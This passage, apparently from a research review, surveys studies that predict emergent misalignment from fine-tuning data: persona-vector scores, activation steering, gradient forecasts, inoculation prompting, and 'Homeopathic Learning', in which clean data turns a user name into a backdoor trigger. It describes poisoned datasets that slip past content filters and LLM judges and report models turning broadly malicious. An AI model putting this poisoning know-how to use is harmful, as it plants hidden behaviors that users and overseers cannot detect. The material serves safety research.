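2. The model under study answers each question ten times under each prompt. A second model, acting as judge, keeps only the answers that show the trait when they should and lack it when they should.
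3. The persona vector v is the average activation on answers with the trait minus the average on answers without it.

A dataset's score is the average of h·v / |v| over its examples, where h is the model's activation on an example before fine-tuning and v is the direction. Such directions seem to form long before fine-tuning. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) found that vectors taken from early snapshots of a model's pretraining could still steer the fully trained model.

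In *Knowingly Wrong*, Villegas-Suarez, Freire and colleagues (2026) tested how well the scores predict misalignment. They fine-tuned Qwen3.6-27B on wrong answers about mathematics, trivia, cooking and sports, sorted into five levels of wrongness. After training on the mildest mathematical errors, 4% of the model's answers to unrelated questions were misaligned, compared with over 60% after training on the worst. The scores for dishonesty, overconfidence and machiavellianism also rose with the level of wrongness, so in this comparison they tracked misalignment.

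The scores failed to predict which data would misalign the model more when the researchers kept the false claim fixed and changed how the data presented it. For each of 12 facts, they generated two sets of answers. In one, a system prompt had told the model to assert a false version of the fact and never admit it was false. In the other, the prompt had described a world in which the false version was true. The researchers removed these prompts before fine-tuning. The first set misaligned the model more for 11 of the 12 facts, but the two sets had similar scores on all eight traits. Both scored higher than true versions of the same data on traits such as dishonesty, so the projection detected falsehood but did not predict how much the data would misalign the model. Content filters could not separate the two sets either, and data that pass a content screen can still misalign a model.

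The model's beliefs were more informative. In each of the four domains, the less the model believed the training answers before fine-tuning, the more misaligned it became. The correlations were above 0.8 on one set of questions and above 0.7 on another, though each rests on only a handful of datasets. Among the 12 facts, misalignment in the first version correlated at 0.96 with how strongly the model still represented the truth after training, but nobody can measure that in advance.

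### Simulating the effect of training

Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *From Data to Behavior*, try to predict the behavior itself. They run the untrained model on each training example, record its activation at the last token, and average these activations over the dataset. When the model answers a test question, they change its activation a in each layer to

a + αh̄,

where h̄ is the average for that layer and α is a coefficient. The prediction is the model's behavior with this change.

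Some of the training sets rely on subliminal learning, in which a model picks up a trait from data with no visible connection to it. In one set, people and language models had removed any text related to pandas, but fine-tuning on the rest still made the model more likely to name the panda as its favorite animal. The table shows results for Qwen3-14B. The first four rows give the share of answers that named the target, and the last two give the share of answers to harmful requests that were unsafe.

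| Training data | Before | Predicted | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Panda | 13.4% | 25.8% | 30.0% |
| United Kingdom | 5.4% | 13.0% | 11.2% |
| Ronald Reagan | 9.4% | 22.0% | 98.4% |
| New York City | 75.8% | 83.0% | 3.4% |
| Harmless instructions, no safety topics | 40.8% | 52.1% | 44.9% |
| Insecure code | 40.8% | 44.9% | 45.4% |

The predictions for pandas and the United Kingdom were close. For Reagan, the method predicted the right direction but much too small a change, and for New York City it predicted the wrong direction. Neither searching for keywords nor having a language model judge the text detected anything in any of the first four datasets. For pandas, the method took about 450 seconds of computing, compared with about 2,500 for fine-tuning.

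These numbers are hard to interpret as forecasts because they depend on the choice of α. Wang and colleagues tried values between 0 and 8 and reported the best result. For the harmless instructions, the predicted rate was 52.1% at α = 2 but 1.1% at α = 3, because large coefficients make the output nonsensical. A forecast would need a rule for choosing α without knowing the outcome.

Unlike a gradient step, the method also doesn't account for the model's error on each example. An answer the model would have given anyway has almost no effect on training, but it counts fully in the average activation, as does everything the dataset has in common with ordinary text.

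### Predicting which questions will go wrong

A fine-tuned model can give harmful answers to some unrelated questions and normal answers to others. Zhang and colleagues tried to predict these differences from the activations that the test questions produced before fine-tuning. For each question's activation a, they computed (a·d)² with each of 150 randomly chosen activations d, then fitted a linear regression from these numbers to the alignment scores after fine-tuning. On questions left out of the fit, the regression explained 20% to 50% of the variation in scores. Fitting the regression requires scores from a model that has already been fine-tuned, so this method cannot replace the training run.

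Part of the explanation may be how closely the test questions resemble the training prompts. The more a question's activation overlapped with the main directions of the training prompts' activations, the more its shift during fine-tuning resembled theirs. In one layer, this overlap explained about 84% of the variation in similarity, compared with 3% for overlap with random directions. In the linear example, too, training affects other requests through the part of the input they share with the training data.

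Nadaf instead used the first step of training. Let M be the log-probability of a misaligned answer to a test question minus that of an aligned answer. The forecast for the question is

∇M · u, with u = −sign(∇L),

where L is the training loss and u is the direction of Adam's first step. In Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, the forecasts had correlations of 0.77 to 0.80 with how far M actually moved on different questions, over as many as 375 steps.

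The same calculation does little to identify dangerous datasets. A first training step on harmless chat raised M more, relative to its length, than a first step on insecure code. The forecast was slightly higher for insecure code than for identical code presented as educational, but the trained models' written answers showed no such difference. Nadaf concludes that the forecast mostly captures how easily the answer to each question can shift.

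#### Schedules and response length

A different schedule of step sizes might find a better solution if gradient descent could easily reach one. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* reports trying 29 schedules on one model and one dataset of risky financial advice. No run clearly behaved better on other questions while achieving an equal or lower training loss. Some runs seemed up to 17 points better on a 100-point scale when tested on only 24 questions, but with 320 questions the largest such advantage was about 2 points. This is consistent with linear regression, where the step size makes no difference to the solution. But the schedules may also have been too similar to produce different solutions.

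A property of the training data that nobody intended to vary can matter more than the intended difference. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct on risky financial advice, then on safe advice, then on risky advice again. About 40 examples of safe advice realigned the model, and the second round of risky advice failed to misalign it. But the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. When the researchers matched the lengths, the second round of risky advice misaligned the model again.

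Length and safety were confounded in this dataset, as were the features in the previous section. A predictor fitted to such experiments could appear to measure safety while measuring length. Rao and colleagues also looked for a sudden turn in the direction of the weight changes, which earlier work had linked to the onset of misalignment. They saw one during the first round of training, but it did not coincide with the change in behavior and did not recur in later rounds.

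### Correlation, intervention and condition

Each predictor above correlates with outcomes over some collection of datasets or questions, but the correlation can fail on another collection, as it did for the persona scores when only the presentation of a false fact changed. The conditions on the data for linear models are stronger because they guarantee the outcome for every dataset that meets them.

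Interventions give stronger evidence about causes. Nadaf took a model before fine-tuning and compared its activations on the same text under two prompts, one describing the speaker as reckless and the other as cautious. This comparison yielded a small set of directions. Removing them from the activations throughout fine-tuning reduced the share of misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero, while removing the same number of random directions had no effect. Adding the directions to a model that had never been fine-tuned produced misaligned answers up to 45.4% of the time.

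These results show that the directions matter, at least in this model, but not which datasets will activate them. Removing the directions also prevented the model from learning the narrow behavior it was being trained on, so the experiment did not produce the narrow solution a trainer might want.

For now, the best forecasts come from running a similar experiment. Hunter, Terry and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution*, trained three models toward each of 24 traits, using 50 examples per trait, and measured the side effects on the other 23. Some were unwelcome; training for cooperation, for instance, made models more likely to comply with harmful requests. The table shows the rank correlation between several forecasts and the measured side effects.

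| Basis of the forecast | Rank correlation |
|---|---|
| The same training on the other models | 0.71 |
| A system prompt asking the same model for the trait | 0.58 |
| Claude Opus 5.5's predictions from descriptions of the traits | about 0.35 |
| Correlations between similar traits in people | 0.32 |

A system prompt is an easy test to run because it requires no training. But it tests only the trait the trainer has in mind, so it would not reveal an unintended trait that the model learns from the data.

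### Instructions that change what the data teach

Adding an instruction to the training prompts can change what a model learns from the same answers. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on answers to math problems written entirely in Spanish and in capital letters. With no instruction, the model learned both habits. When every training example began with the system prompt "You always speak in Spanish", the model answered in English without the prompt, though it still often used capitals. When the instruction was to capitalize instead, the model still often answered in Spanish but didn't use capitals.

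The same method works against emergent misalignment. Training with the system prompt "You are a malicious, evil assistant" and testing without it greatly reduced the misalignment caused by three datasets, including one of insecure code. The effect depended on the prompt's meaning. A prompt that mentioned subtle errors in the code also worked, but a nearly identical one that only mentioned writing code did not.

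Tan and colleagues suggest that the instruction makes the answers less surprising, so training has less to change. In the linear example, suppose an instruction raises the output on a coding request to 0.9. The error falls from 1 to 0.1, and if we ignore learning about the instruction itself, the weight change shrinks from (0.2, 0.4) to (0.02, 0.04). The output on other requests is then 0.08 instead of 0.8. The same explanation fits the finding that models become more misaligned when they disbelieve the training answers, since those answers leave a large error.

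The example oversimplifies by implying that the model would not learn to write insecure code either. In the experiments, models still wrote insecure code without the instruction. Tan and colleagues think this may be because the prompt describes a malicious character without mentioning code, so it accounts for the broad trait but the model still has to learn the narrow one.

Inoculation can also leave a model misaligned when its prompt contains certain cues. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) found that models trained this way behaved well on standard questions but became misaligned under prompts that resembled the inoculation prompt, even some with the opposite meaning. Mixing in ordinary data had a similar result. After training on 20% insecure code and 80% ordinary chat, GPT-4o gave almost no misaligned answers to the standard questions, but 22.3% of its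 answers were misaligned when a system prompt asked for them as a Python string.

This partly matches the linear example, which predicts that ordinary conversations move the harmful behavior from the feature that all requests share to the one that marks coding requests. But under the coding cue, the model gave broadly malicious answers even to questions that were not about code. The ordinary data had therefore restricted the malicious character to certain prompts without narrowing it to writing insecure code.

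### How clean data can strengthen poisoned data

In these experiments, ordinary data confined a trait that a model could learn from the harmful data alone. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found cases in which a model learns almost nothing from the harmful data until clean data are added. They told Qwen3-8B to answer only in German, then had it continue lists of numbers for a user named Michael. The 5,000 lists it produced, which contained no German, were the poisoned examples. The clean examples were lists the same model wrote without the German instruction, for users with other names or no name.

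A copy of the model that trained only on the poisoned lists never answered in German. With 100,000 clean lists added, it answered 72% of ordinary questions in German if they mentioned Michael, and none if they did not. The name had become the trigger of a backdoor, a behavior that appears only when a certain cue is present. Longer training does not explain the result, because the same number of steps on the poisoned lists alone produced no German. The effect also appeared in three quite different settings:

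| Poisoned data | Behavior measured with the trigger present | Poison only | With clean data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obsolete bird names, given to Michael | 19th-century persona | 8.1% | 71.9% |
| Cheating on tasks, under an inoculation prompt | misaligned answers | 6.7% | 15.7% |
| Digits 0–4 with a white patch, labeled 7 | other patched digits classified as 7 | 9.8% | 60.5% |

In the second row, the clean examples were normal answers under a normal system prompt. The inoculation prompt therefore distinguished the bad examples from the clean ones and became a trigger. An instruction that protects a model when every example includes it can have a different effect when only the bad examples do.

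#### A separating feature as the explanation

Clarke and colleagues explain the effect with a linear regression on two features, the task (continuing a list of numbers) and the trigger (the name). Every poisoned example has both, so either could predict the trait. The clean examples have the task without the trait, so only the trigger separates the two groups.

Let t and g be the amounts that the task and the trigger contribute to the output on a poisoned example, where the target is 1. There are p poisoned and n clean examples, and q measures how similar the clean task is to the poisoned one, from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (identical). Training with a penalty on large weight changes minimizes

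p(1 − t − g)² + (A + qn)t² + Cg².

The constants A and C come from the penalty, and each is inversely proportional to the square of its feature's scale. The task is a much larger feature than a name, so A is much smaller than C. At the minimum, (A + qn)t = Cg, which gives

g = 1 / (1 + C/p + C/(A + qn)).

An ordinary question that mentions Michael contains the trigger but not the task, so g is the share of the trait that appears there. With A = 50 and C = 1,500, values that the paper chose for illustration, the formula gives:

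| Poisoned examples | Clean examples | Similarity q | Share of the trait, g |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 0 | – | 0.03 |
| 100,000 | 0 | – | 0.03 |
| 5,000 | 5,000 | 1 | 0.63 |
| 5,000 | 100,000 | 1 | 0.76 |
| 5,000 | 100,000 | 0 | 0.03 |
| 500 | 100,000 | 1 | 0.25 |

As in the code classifier, the feature with the larger scale dominates until there are counterexamples to it, which here are the clean examples. Adding more clean examples helps only because of the penalty. If the penalty shrinks to zero, A and C vanish, and a single clean example with q above zero moves the whole trait to the trigger.

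Several results support the account. Removing the names from all examples reduced the rate of German answers to zero in each of nine settings. Replacing the clean lists with general instructions, which involve a different task, also reduced it to zero. The activations changed as the account predicts. Training on poisoned lists alone moved them slightly toward German whether or not the prompt mentioned Michael. Training on the mixture moved them about six times as far when the prompt mentioned Michael and hardly at all when it mentioned other names.

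Other results do not fit:

- The formula limits g to A/(A + C) without clean data, however many poisoned examples there are. But Gemma-3-4b-it, a second model, learned the German backdoor from 50,000 or more poisoned lists alone.
- For a training set of fixed size, g is largest when the poisoned share is √q/(1 + √q). With 30,000 lists, the observed peak was at 30%, which would require q to be about 0.18. That seems low for clean prompts that differ from the poisoned ones mainly in the name, although the peak moved when the researchers repeated the experiment.
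- The formula has no place for the optimizer. Gemma learned the backdoor with a variant of Adam but never with plain stochastic gradient descent, though those runs may simply have trained too little.

The formula gives a condition that implies an outcome for ridge regression (linear regression with this penalty). Clarke and colleagues present it only as a hypothesis about language models.

Even so, the experiments expose a weakness in any predictor that scores examples separately and averages the results. Persona projections do this, and so does the average activation that Wang and colleagues tested, though only on unmixed data. Adding 100,000 clean lists to 5,000 poisoned ones reduces the poisoned lists' weight in such an average to less than 5%. Yet with that addition, the rate of German answers to Michael rose from zero to 72%.
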